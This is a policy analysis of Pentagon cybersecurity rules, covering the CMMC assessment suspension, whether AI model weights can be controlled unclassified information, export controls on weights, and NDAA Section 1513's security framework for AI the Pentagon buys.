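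The government could reduce that burden without dropping the check. CSIS suggests ten-year loans that companies repay through their contract rates and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants. Congress was considering a $50 million grant program before the suspension, according to Pillsbury. At DoD's estimated price, that would pay for assessments of about 490 small companies, which would help but is far too little for tens of thousands of firms.

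### Is an outside check worth having?

Davies made her strongest argument at a cybersecurity conference in Washington in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security", she said, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. An assessment shows the state of a company's security on one occasion, but attackers and networks keep changing. She wanted continuous checks that kept pace with the threat. She also complained that CMMC does little to keep a factory running during an attack, because it concentrates on protecting data.

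Both complaints are fair, but they apply equally to self-assessment, which the shop also repeats only every three years against the same requirements. The suspension removed the outside assessor without adding the continuous monitoring Davies wants. Her argument is a good reason to improve outside assessment, but it does not explain why DoD should go without it in the meantime.

MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had argued during the rulemaking that in-person, independent audits were "a fundamental necessity" for making sure contractors did what their contracts required. MITRE knew from its own government assessments how demanding they could be. The evidence on self-reporting supports its view. In 2022, DoD's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten had violated the NIST standard, according to CSIS.

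McLaughlin and Rishikof add that the two July memoranda discuss burdens and red tape but never mention China, Russia, espionage or the theft of military technology. DoD therefore considered the cost of compliance without weighing it against the harm a theft would do. They argue that the suspension will make it harder for DoD to tell which contractors are insecure, though they do not claim that it will cause any particular breach.

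Small firms argue instead that compliance takes time and money away from production. Callye Keen runs Kform, a small defense manufacturer in Virginia. Davies, Duffey and SBA's administrator, Kelly Loeffler, visited the company three days after the announcement. Keen said that each year he has to choose between buying a machine, hiring an engineer and paying for compliance (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*). If enough firms like his leave, DoD may be unable to replace them.

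Some suppliers do seem to be leaving. Three aerospace companies told Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone that each had a handful of suppliers who would not comply with the stricter CMMC requirements, such as the audit. Losing even one supplier can matter if nobody else makes the part. But a supplier that won't accept an audit may also be refusing the security measures the audit would test. DoD still requires those measures, so the suspension would keep such a supplier in the market only because nobody would check whether it had them in place.

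Universities also do defense research, and much of their work is very different from a machine shop's. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked DoD for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts, according to Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. More flexible requirements would suit a university whose researchers share equipment and move between projects, but they would also make it harder to compare security between universities.

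Companies that had already been certified lost an advantage they had paid for. If each of the 1,666 certificates cost what DoD estimates for a small company, their holders spent about $170 million on assessments in eight months. Davies told them the money was not wasted because it had improved national security, which is true of money spent fixing weaknesses. But much of a certificate's value came from qualifying for contracts that uncertified competitors could not win, and DoD can no longer reserve contracts for certified companies. A company that paid early is now in a weaker position than one that waited, and an AI lab asked to invest ahead of a federal security deadline would have reason to take that into account.

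### Whether DoD could do this by memorandum

McLaughlin and Rishikof think these companies may have a legal case. DoD adopted both CMMC regulations after public comment, and they remain in force. An agency normally must follow the same process to change such a regulation. When it reverses a policy, it must also give reasons and consider those who relied on the old one. The memoranda do not mention the firms that paid for certificates or trained assessors.

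DoD's best defense is that its regulation already provided for a gradual rollout and let program managers choose the CMMC level for each contract. McLaughlin and Rishikof accept that this probably allows DoD to delay Phase 2, but they doubt it allows DoD to delete requirements from contracts already signed.

They consider the ban on waivers the clearest violation, because the regulation lets senior officials grant waivers case by case. The ban may matter less than they suggest. Once DoD has removed outside assessments, the main requirement left to waive is a self-assessment, and few companies would go to court over that.

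A successful lawsuit might also help only the companies that brought it. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal regulations easier to challenge but have limited courts' power to block a policy nationwide. McLaughlin and Rishikof therefore expect Congress to be the more effective check.

### The review and the October disclosures

DoD set up a CMMC Reform Task Force, with members from across the department, SBA and the White House, and gave it 60 days. DoD also asked the public seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced. In the first, it asked respondents to list their five "most prohibitive" costs, burdens or challenges. In others, it asked which security measures reduced risk the most, which cost a lot for little benefit, and how DoD could simplify self-assessment.

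Davis Wright Tremaine took these questions as a sign that DoD might change the 110 requirements themselves as well as how it checks them. None of the questions was directly about whether outside assessment was worth keeping.

DoD received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, by the August 14 deadline. Davies said that more than half of the respondents favored putting CMMC on hold and seeking some reform. This is weak evidence for the suspension because the respondents chose to take part, the questions invited complaints, and "some level of reform" could appeal as much to someone who wants clearer rules and better assessors as to someone who wants no assessors at all. MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* found cybersecurity leaders split between limited changes to outside assessment and a broader shift toward measuring results.

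The Cyber AB and its assessors wanted to keep certification but accepted that it needed improvement. In its response, The Cyber AB backed changes to reduce duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements.

The review period ended on September 11, according to MeriTalk. Davies had said the task force would get about 15 more days to compile its findings, and that she hoped to publish its report soon afterward.

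On October 26, Federal News Network reported on internal DoD summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. *CMMC Pause*, an account of the reporting by the security company Hive Systems, says respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about the cost of outside assessments, which was one expense among several.

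The summaries weaken DoD's case because licenses and specialized systems are mostly costs of meeting the standard, which DoD left in force. They do not refute it completely, since documentation costs more when an assessor will examine it, and companies already driven out of defense work may not have answered. But suspending outside assessments was a poor way to relieve the burdens contractors mentioned most.

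DoD is largely responsible for the uncertainty about what to protect. Davies's office acknowledged in an online post that industry and defense leaders saw the government's labeling of CUI as a "primary operational challenge". Respondents asked for mandatory, disciplined marking and clearer guidance on common types of data. Auditors had found a similar problem in 2023. Better labels would lower costs for careful companies without weakening their security, since they could stop protecting material that does not need it.

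The next day, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Over a longer period, DoD could give credit for work done under other security standards, change the deadlines for closing gaps, and move to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

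A narrower restart would address the shortage of assessors most directly. At 400 assessments a month, a rate that McLaughlin and Rishikof estimate C3PAOs had passed by June, C3PAOs could keep about 14,400 companies certified on a three-year cycle. That is less than a fifth of the 76,000 companies in DoD's plan but more than the number of medium and large companies on the list. DoD could reserve these certifications for the contractors whose information would do the most damage if lost, including small ones, and let the rest continue to assess themselves.

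As of October 30, DoD had not approved any of these options or set a new date for Phase 2, which had been due to begin on November 10.

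## Could model weights be designated as controlled unclassified information?

DoD's CUI rules will cover an AI model's weights only if the weights count as CUI. Most don't, because labs train their commercial models with their own money. But a copy of those weights can become CUI once the government holds it or pays for it.

A web search found no proposal to apply the CUI label to privately held weights, though it could have missed one. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization law comes closest, since it mentions model weights and refers DoD to CMMC, but it covers only AI that DoD acquires.

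### Five cases

Information is CUI only if it has a link to the government and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it.

A commercial model that a lab trained with its own money and keeps on its own systems fails the first test, however much harm its theft could do. An agency could not solve this by marking the weights anyway, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines misuse of CUI to include marking information that does not qualify. The National Archives could not solve it by adding a category to its registry either, because the program covers only unclassified information "throughout the executive branch".

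If the lab licenses that model to DoD, whether the weights are CUI depends on where they are. If DoD staff send questions to the lab's servers over the internet, the weights never leave the lab, so their status doesn't change. The questions may be CUI, however, and the servers that process them would then need protection. This would also protect the weights loaded on those servers, but not the lab's other copies.

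If DoD installs the model on its own computers, the government possesses that copy, which can be CUI if a law permits agencies to control it. The lab's original stays outside the program because it did not come from DoD. The question is hardest when the lab runs a copy on servers reserved for DoD. DoD could argue that the lab possesses this copy "for" an agency, a word the rule does not define. The lab could answer that the copy is its own product, which it uses to provide a service. The lab's reading seems slightly better, but DoD would be wiser to settle the security terms in the contract than to leave the point to a court.

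A model fine-tuned (trained further) on CUI is probably CUI itself. The rule covers re-use, which includes restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document, and it defines documents to include "electronic data compilations from which information can be obtained". Models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, so fine-tuned weights plausibly fit. The lab could argue against the label more strongly if tests showed that nobody could extract the data. Weights fine-tuned on government data that was never CUI, such as published weather records, would qualify only if the lab made them for an agency and some other law permitted control.

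The original model is not CUI even when the fine-tuned version is. The two share most of their abilities, so a spy who wanted the general model could avoid the CUI protections by stealing the original.

A model built under a defense contract is the clearest case for the CUI label, since the lab created it for an agency. If DoD paid for a model to steer drones, the weights would very likely be CUI, even if they were stored on the lab's own servers. But a lab would more likely adapt a model it already had than build one from scratch, which raises the problem of mixed funding again. The adapted version would probably be CUI, while the starting model probably would not.

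The last case is a lab that gives its weights to a government evaluator. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, labs could voluntarily give the government a preview of "covered models" under the June 2026 executive order. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. If the evaluators only send the model questions, the government never possesses the weights. If the lab hands over the files, the agency's copy can be CUI, and so can a copy held by a company that tests the model for the agency, but the lab's own copy is still not CUI. The evaluator could therefore have to follow federal security rules for its copy while the lab followed none for the original. If the evaluator sent the lab a report on how to defeat the model's safeguards, that report might also be CUI because it came from an agency, and the lab would then have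 to protect the report but not the weights.

### Which registry category would fit

The second test requires a category in the registry, and three look plausible.

Controlled Technical Information, the bracket drawing's category, covers technical data and software with a military or space application. Its examples include executable code, which weights resemble, and the drone model would fit. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model would. Such a model might help an engineer write missile guidance software, but so might a spreadsheet program. If being potentially useful for military work were enough, the category would cover most commercial software that DoD holds.

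Export Controlled is a category for information whose export the government restricts. A frontier model can probably generate technical information covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for weapons, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal. That doesn't mean the regulations cover the model's weights. The article treats outputs as a separate problem, because a foreign user may be able to get the information through an ordinary account without stealing anything. Weights would fit this category only if an export rule controlled the weights themselves, as one did from January 2025 to November 2026.

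Proprietary business information is the category that most easily fits weights that a lab gives to an agency. But one of the main laws behind it, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose companies' secrets and does not require the lab to protect anything. Weights would also still have to pass the first test under any of the three categories, because a category matters only for information that already has a link to the government.

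### The export control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, placed some model weights under export control. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. It applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. According to the National Law Review, a company needed a license to send such weights to any country. The bureau would normally approve licenses for a list of close allies and refuse them for all other countries.

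The bureau chose this measure because it considered computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The control did not apply to weights that a developer had published. The threshold would also have risen if someone published a more advanced model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because closed models trained with fewer operations than that one would have dropped out of the control, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The bureau therefore aimed to control only weights that a foreign government could not download.

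The rule also set security standards much stricter than those for CUI. CUI Basic requires only moderate protection for confidentiality. Data centers abroad that wanted to hold the controlled weights under the rule's special authorizations had to treat them as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the standards covered tampering as well as theft. These data centers also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used. Companies seeking the rule's data center authorizations needed an accredited outside assessor to confirm their compliance every year.

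One requirement was designed specifically for weights. The operator had to review every interface through which someone could reach them, directly or indirectly, and cap the rate at which information could leave. If the permitted rate would let a thief extract the weights within six months, the operator could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that returned answers to questions. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 words a second. A busy commercial model sends out far more than that, so its operator could not rely on the cap alone and would also have to make sure that the traffic consisted of answers. NIST SP 800-171, which was written for documents such as the bracket drawing, has no equivalent requirement.

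These standards applied to companies that wanted to hold advanced chips or weights abroad. A lab that kept its weights on servers in the United States did not have to meet the standards, even though a foreign intelligence service could attack those servers just as well.

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in stages. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A legal decision by Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although many accounts treat the announcement as its end. The department told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule. It formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule mainly about foreign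 companies' remote use of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the control on weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. There is therefore no record of how well the control or the security standards would have worked.

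### What a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss

A law on model weights would need a way to identify the few models worth protecting, and the 2025 threshold is an obvious candidate. It is easy to state, and before training ends, a lab already knows roughly how much computation it has used.

But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A lab that trains more efficiently than a rival could have a model that falls below the threshold but is more capable than a rival's model above it. An agency that had to estimate the computation from outside the lab could also misjudge which models the law covered.

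Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. As developers learn to get more from the same computation, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models while still covering older ones not worth stealing. The bureau's provision on published models would have exempted some of the older ones, but it could only raise the threshold, so it would not have covered capable models trained with less computation.

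An agency could instead test what a model can do. The classified threshold in the June 2026 order may work this way, but a lab cannot apply a secret test to its own models, and it needs to know which weights to protect before a government evaluator sees them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the developer as a whole, because some risks, such as the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders, do not depend on the properties of any one model. This approach suits security well because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a law could require each to protect the unreleased weights of all its models above some modest size. Computation could still help decide which companies to include, but a lab would not escape the duty by training one model efficiently.

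### A law that binds private holders directly

The CUI program cannot impose such a duty, because it applies to private companies only through agreements. Congress could, and it has already done so for several other kinds of unclassified information, three of which have their own categories in the CUI registry.

| Information | Law | Who must protect it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information: security measures for nuclear plants and materials | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 | Companies with nuclear licenses, and others who hold the information | Civil fines, and prosecution for willful violations |
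| Sensitive Security Information: details that could help someone attack transport | Section 114(r) of title 49, U.S. Code | Airlines, airports, ports and others covered by the regulations | Civil fines |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information: chemical plants' weaknesses and security plans | Section 623 of title 6, U.S. Code | The plants, and others who receive the information | Civil fines |

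Safeguards Information is the most useful precedent. The operator of a nuclear plant writes its own security plan, at its own expense, and keeps it on its own computers. Federal statute and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require the operator to protect that plan even if it has no government contract. The CUI label matters mainly for the government's copies. If Congress passed a similar law for model weights, labs would have to secure them even if they were not designated as CUI.

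The comparison has limits. A nuclear plant's security plan is sensitive because it could help an attacker damage the plant, and its owner doesn't want to sell it, whereas a model is valuable in itself and the lab makes money by letting customers use it. Nuclear plants also have a regulator that can inspect them and revoke their licenses, while no federal agency licenses AI labs. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's "voluntary" review amounts to a de facto licensing regime. Even if that is right, labs would be under pressure to show the government their models, with no duty to protect them from theft. A law on weights would have to create a regulator or give the job to an existing agency.

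Congress would also have to keep the law in force. It let the chemical security program expire in July 2023, and a lab might hesitate to rebuild its data centers to comply with a rule that could lapse in a few years.

A new law would not have to adopt the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The CUI rule requires agencies to use that standard for private systems unless the underlying law or regulation prescribes its own safeguards. Congress could therefore authorize stricter measures designed for model weights, such as the 2025 rule's limits on outgoing data, and agencies would apply them to their own copies of the weights as CUI Specified.

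Existing export law might offer a faster way to impose security requirements on labs. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to get a license before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models, it bound a private lab overnight by letter, without a contract. Letting a foreign employee see controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. Frontier labs employ many foreign nationals, so the department could in principle require licenses for their access to weights and make good security a condition of each license.

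That would be a weak foundation. Mayer Brown calls the department's claim of authority over AI models novel. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of the department's advisory opinions, which companies have long relied on, take the opposite view of cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department withdrew the order after 18 days, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. A lab could also avoid the security conditions by denying foreign staff access to the weights, without protecting the weights any better against hackers.

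### Open-weight models

A common objection to controlling weights is that good ones are already freely available. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), even skeptical observers rated it about level with the best public models from early 2026. If a rival can download something nearly as good, spending heavily to secure American weights may seem pointless.

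This is a good argument against protecting old models, but not the newest ones. A lead of months can matter a great deal if the new model finds software flaws the old one missed, and labs also have unreleased models that are further ahead. A designation could expire when comparable weights become public, much as a CUI marking can carry an end date. The 2025 rule's rising threshold had a similar effect.

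Deciding what should happen when a lab wants to publish weights that the law covers is harder. The White House promised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the 2025 rule would not inhibit publication "in any way". The Trump administration's review framework, completed in August 2026, also left out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

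It can make sense to fine a lab for letting spies steal a file that it could legally post online the next day. A lab that chooses to publish can first test the model and remove dangerous abilities, while a thief takes whatever is there. Publication also gives defenders the same weights as attackers. If the government believes that some weights are too dangerous for anyone to publish, it needs a separate power to stop publication. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered such restrictions, but in its *Recommendations* it chose to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some later. Any such power has to work before release, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

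### Speech and property

How serious the free speech objection is also depends on the difference between theft and publication. Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But an essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Courts would then uphold a restriction only if it passed strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. The essay acknowledges that the point is contestable.

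Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws on AI systems and weights could be unconstitutional but not that the First Amendment is an obstacle to all of them.

A law that only required labs to guard their weights could probably survive a First Amendment challenge under any of these views. The lab could still publish the weights, describe them or sell access to them, and a foreign spy has no free-speech right to steal them. A ban on publication would be much more vulnerable, as would CUI-style limits on sharing if officials could use them to stop a lab from showing its weights to outside researchers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Those protections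 might include published criteria, short deadlines for decisions and quick access to a court.

The government may also owe compensation if it takes trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they can be property. A duty to secure weights costs the lab money, but it protects their value and leaves the lab free to own, use and sell them. The lab would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government forbade it to sell the model or forced it to hand over the weights, and the strongest claim if an agency promised confidentiality and then disclosed them. The risk of disclosure is a reason for evaluators to test models on the lab's premises where they can.

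### Foreign staff and unnecessary secrecy

The June order showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users. On June 26, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos but, according to Mayer Brown, did not address Fable. A permanent rule of this kind could drive away researchers the labs would struggle to replace.

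The CUI program does not require this, since limits such as "no foreign dissemination" are optional. The 2025 export rule exempted the permanent employees of companies based in the United States and listed allied countries. For data centers abroad, it restricted access based on work history. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China and certain other countries, and they had to look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there. Screening by work history is fairer than screening by citizenship and probably works better, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American too. But it relies on honest employment records, and it would exclude some people who left those governments because they opposed them.

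Over-designation is the objection with the most evidence. DoD's auditors found officials adding limits on sharing that are meant to be exceptions under the CUI program, and contractors complained that they could not tell what they had to protect. A lab produces many versions of a model through training, compression and adaptation. If every version were labeled, staff would spend their time on paperwork for files that spies are unlikely to want. Labeling only the final version would let a thief take an unlabeled one saved a day earlier.

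The nuclear law offers a partial answer, since section 147 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply only the minimum restrictions needed. A law on weights could do the same and exempt versions clearly weaker than what is already public. It should also require the agency to publish its reasons as far as it safely can. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticized the government for publishing neither the June order nor its reasons, which led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. A lab that receives such an order has little to challenge, and other labs cannot learn from it what to protect.

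## Congress orders a security framework for AI bought by the Pentagon, December 2025 to 2026

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders DoD to write security rules that cover model weights, without using the CUI label. The section applies to AI that DoD acquires, no matter who paid to develop it.

The idea for the framework appeared in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the law. Friedman (2025), in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*, reported that the same bill ordered a study of CMMC's effects on small businesses. The committee was therefore preparing to extend defense security rules to AI while already worried about their cost.

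### What DoD has to write

Congress defined the covered technology as any AI system that DoD acquires, plus all the components involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists source code, model weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and the software developers use to test whether a system is trustworthy. Developers normally keep much of this to themselves, since a customer who licenses a model does not need its training data.

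DoD must first develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. It must cover theft, tampering, counterfeit parts, monitoring, incident reporting and poisoned data, meaning training data that an attacker has altered to make a model misbehave. The law mentions insider threats only in a passage about DoD's own workforce. Because the list is not exhaustive, DoD could also cover insider threats from the labs' employees, who are closest to the original weights, but the law does not specifically require it to.

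Security must be proportional to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of someone stealing or tampering with the technology. DoD must prioritize the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, command of military forces, weapons and classified information. This tier should therefore be stricter than anything in CMMC, whose highest level is for unclassified information, though the word "similar" gives DoD some discretion.

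Other parts of the law favor more general rules. Where feasible, DoD must design the extra requirements to apply to all its software, though it may add components specific to highly capable AI. It must also draw on NIST's 800 series of publications, which includes SP 800-171 and SP 800-172. A framework based closely on those two standards might omit measures designed for model weights, such as the cap on outgoing data in the 2025 export rule.

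DoD must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to bind its contractors to the framework. It has to build on CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible". These requirements are more flexible than *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests when it describes the law as directing DoD to put the framework into the DFARS and CMMC.

### The cost of slowing AI down

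When DoD sets the requirements, it must weigh how much they would slow AI development and deployment against how much they would reduce security risks. It must also consider their effect on the country's technological leadership. As far as practicable, it must tailor the requirements to what each company does, so a cloud provider that only stores an encrypted copy of the weights should not face the same rules as the lab that trained them.

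Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), who quote the memo in *The NDAA*, expect DoD to favor speed when it applies Section 1513 as well. They urge Congress to check that DoD takes risks such as tampering seriously.

DoD has already bought technology whose security it could not fully judge. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes an Army memo about a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. The Army's chief technology officer called the system a "black box" and found that the Army could not control who could access what. The Army later said it had dealt with these problems.

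The clause does not have to lead to weak security. If China stole the weights of a leading American model, the United States would lose some of the technological lead that the clause tells DoD to consider, so DoD should count theft as well as delay as a harm to that lead. The law also requires DoD to impose security requirements. But DoD can set them low, and Congress would find it hard to show that DoD had weighed two such uncertain risks wrongly.

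### Which models the law would cover

The law does not define "acquired". If DoD installs a model on its own computers, it has clearly acquired the model. If its staff use a model on a lab's servers, the lab could argue that DoD has bought a service rather than an AI system. That argument is weak, because the law applies to companies that deploy or host AI for DoD, and a lab that runs its model for DoD does both.

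The lab could also argue that the law protects only the copy of the model that DoD uses. Its best support is that the framework is about AI systems "of the Department of Defense" and that DoD must tailor its requirements narrowly. But the law's list of components includes training data and source code, which DoD normally never receives, so the law must apply to the lab's own systems. Protecting one copy of the weights would also achieve little if identical files were exposed elsewhere. DoD could settle the matter by stating in its rules that they cover every copy.

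| Model | Would Section 1513 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on DoD's own computers | Yes | DoD has acquired it |
| Commercial model that DoD uses over the internet | Probably | The lab deploys and hosts it for DoD |
| General model that a lab fine-tuned for DoD | Probably | It is a component of the version DoD acquired |
| Lab's model inside another company's product | Probably, but the lab may have no duty | The lab may have no agreement with DoD |
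| Unreleased model that DoD has not acquired | No | The law covers only any code, data and methods it shares with a model DoD has acquired |
| Model from a lab that does not supply DoD | No | DoD has not acquired it |

If the lab trained the general model with its own money, the lab's copy would not be CUI in any of these cases. Section 1513 therefore covers much more than the CUI program does, at least as written.

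The gap for models inside other companies' products matters because DoD often uses software that a contractor owns. Toh gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir licenses to the Army to analyze satellite images and drone footage. If a product like this contained another lab's model, the seller would have the agreement with DoD. The lab with the original weights would have a duty only if DoD made the seller pass one on, as contractors must under the existing DFARS clause.

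The omission of unreleased models could matter more. A lab's most capable model may be one it has not yet offered to anyone, and the law would protect the previous model's weights but not the new one's. If the lab kept both on the same secured servers, the new model would benefit from that security too, but the lab could instead store them separately.

Labs not covered by the law's security framework can still expect advice. Section 6601 of the defense law requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the NSA will share unclassified and classified versions with private companies. The classified version could be useful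 because the NSA knows more than any lab about how foreign intelligence services work, but no lab has to follow the guidance.

### The deadlines of June and August 2026

Congress set no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update by June 16, 2026.

Section 1512, a companion provision, sets firmer deadlines. DoD had until the same day in June to put in place a department-wide policy on the security of the AI it uses, and until August 31 to report to the armed services committees. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the attacks the policy must address, including malicious code hidden in a model's files and attempts to copy a model by querying it. The policy mainly covers DoD's own practices. The report could matter more to the labs because in it DoD must say what further legal powers or money it needs.

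After the June deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* argued that the framework's content mattered more than whether DoD would report. DoD does not appear to have published the update, the policy or the August report. It may have given them to Congress privately, since the law does not require publication.

DoD suspended outside CMMC assessments on July 13, four weeks after the update was due. If the update relied on CMMC's schedule, the suspension made it out of date.

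The suspension creates a problem for Section 1513, which orders a standard and a contract requirement but does not specify who should check compliance. CMMC would have supplied the assessors, but since the suspension DoD has required only self-assessments. A lab could therefore be required to protect its weights almost as well as a classified military network is protected, while assessing its own compliance.

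DoD still carries out some assessments itself, so it could avoid this by sending DIBCAC to the few leading labs. It could also decide that building on CMMC is not feasible and write separate rules with their own inspections. But either choice would add inspections for AI companies while DoD's leaders are removing them for everyone else.

CMMC reached contracts almost six years after Congress ordered it. At the same pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031, after the labs had replaced their current models many times.

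### The labs' agreements with DoD

DoD could use its agreements with the labs to demand better security sooner. In July 2025, it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025).

In May 2026, DoD announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Some of these companies develop models, and others mainly supply chips or data centers. Section 1513 could cover both kinds, because it applies to storing and hosting AI as well as developing it.

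A classified network's security protects any model on it, but until DoD's new rules exist, the lab decides how to secure its commercial copies of that model.

The legal form of each agreement partly determines what DoD can demand. Ordinary procurement contracts follow the DFARS, including its clause on protecting CUI. DoD can also use an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside most procurement rules. A lab with one of these has to follow the clause only if DoD negotiates for it. The 2025 awards were probably other transactions, because DoD often uses them to try new commercial technology, though both Vincent and ML Strategies call the awards contracts.

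Section 1513 covers any company with a "contract or other agreement", which includes labs working under other transaction agreements. But amending the DFARS would not by itself bind those labs. DoD would have to use the law's alternative, "other similar action", such as putting a standard security clause into all its AI agreements.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these labs has a CMMC status, because DoD does not publish the database that records the statuses. Even knowing a lab's status would tell them little about the security of its model weights, because the lab might keep the weights outside the assessed system.

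### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, DoD and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use of the company's Claude models, particularly in certain surveillance and warfare operations. DoD left Anthropic out of the May agreements, and Vincent reported in October that the dispute was continuing. Because the dispute was about use rather than security, it is only indirect evidence of how a lab would react to security terms.

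It does suggest that a leading lab can refuse DoD's terms far more easily than a machine shop that depends on defense work. The $200 million ceiling on each 2025 award is about what RAND reported it cost to train Google's Gemini Ultra, which is now long out of date. If DoD demanded expensive protection for every copy of a lab's weights, the lab might decide the work was not worth it.

The dispute also shows why DoD's usual sanction, ending its purchases, would work badly against AI labs. DoD can stop buying from a careless machine shop and send its drawings to a safer one, but if it stops buying from a lab, the lab keeps the model weights and no longer has a security duty to DoD. In June, a month after DoD left Anthropic off its list, the Commerce Department considered two of the company's models sensitive enough to restrict their export. Unless Anthropic has another agreement with DoD, a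 framework under Section 1513 would not require it to protect those models from theft.

DoD's need for the best models weakens its position further. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 5 gave DoD 120 days to change its buying procedures so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers helps DoD bargain with each of them, but adopting models quickly leaves less time to inspect the companies that make them.

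Supporters of Section 1513 expect more from DoD's buying power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it will give companies a market incentive to guard against model theft. Crowell & Moring thinks the rules may become a de facto standard beyond national security work. That is plausible for measures that are easiest to apply across a whole lab, such as stronger login rules. It is less likely for costly measures that a lab could confine to the systems it uses for DoD, so it matters whether DoD's rules cover every copy of the weights.

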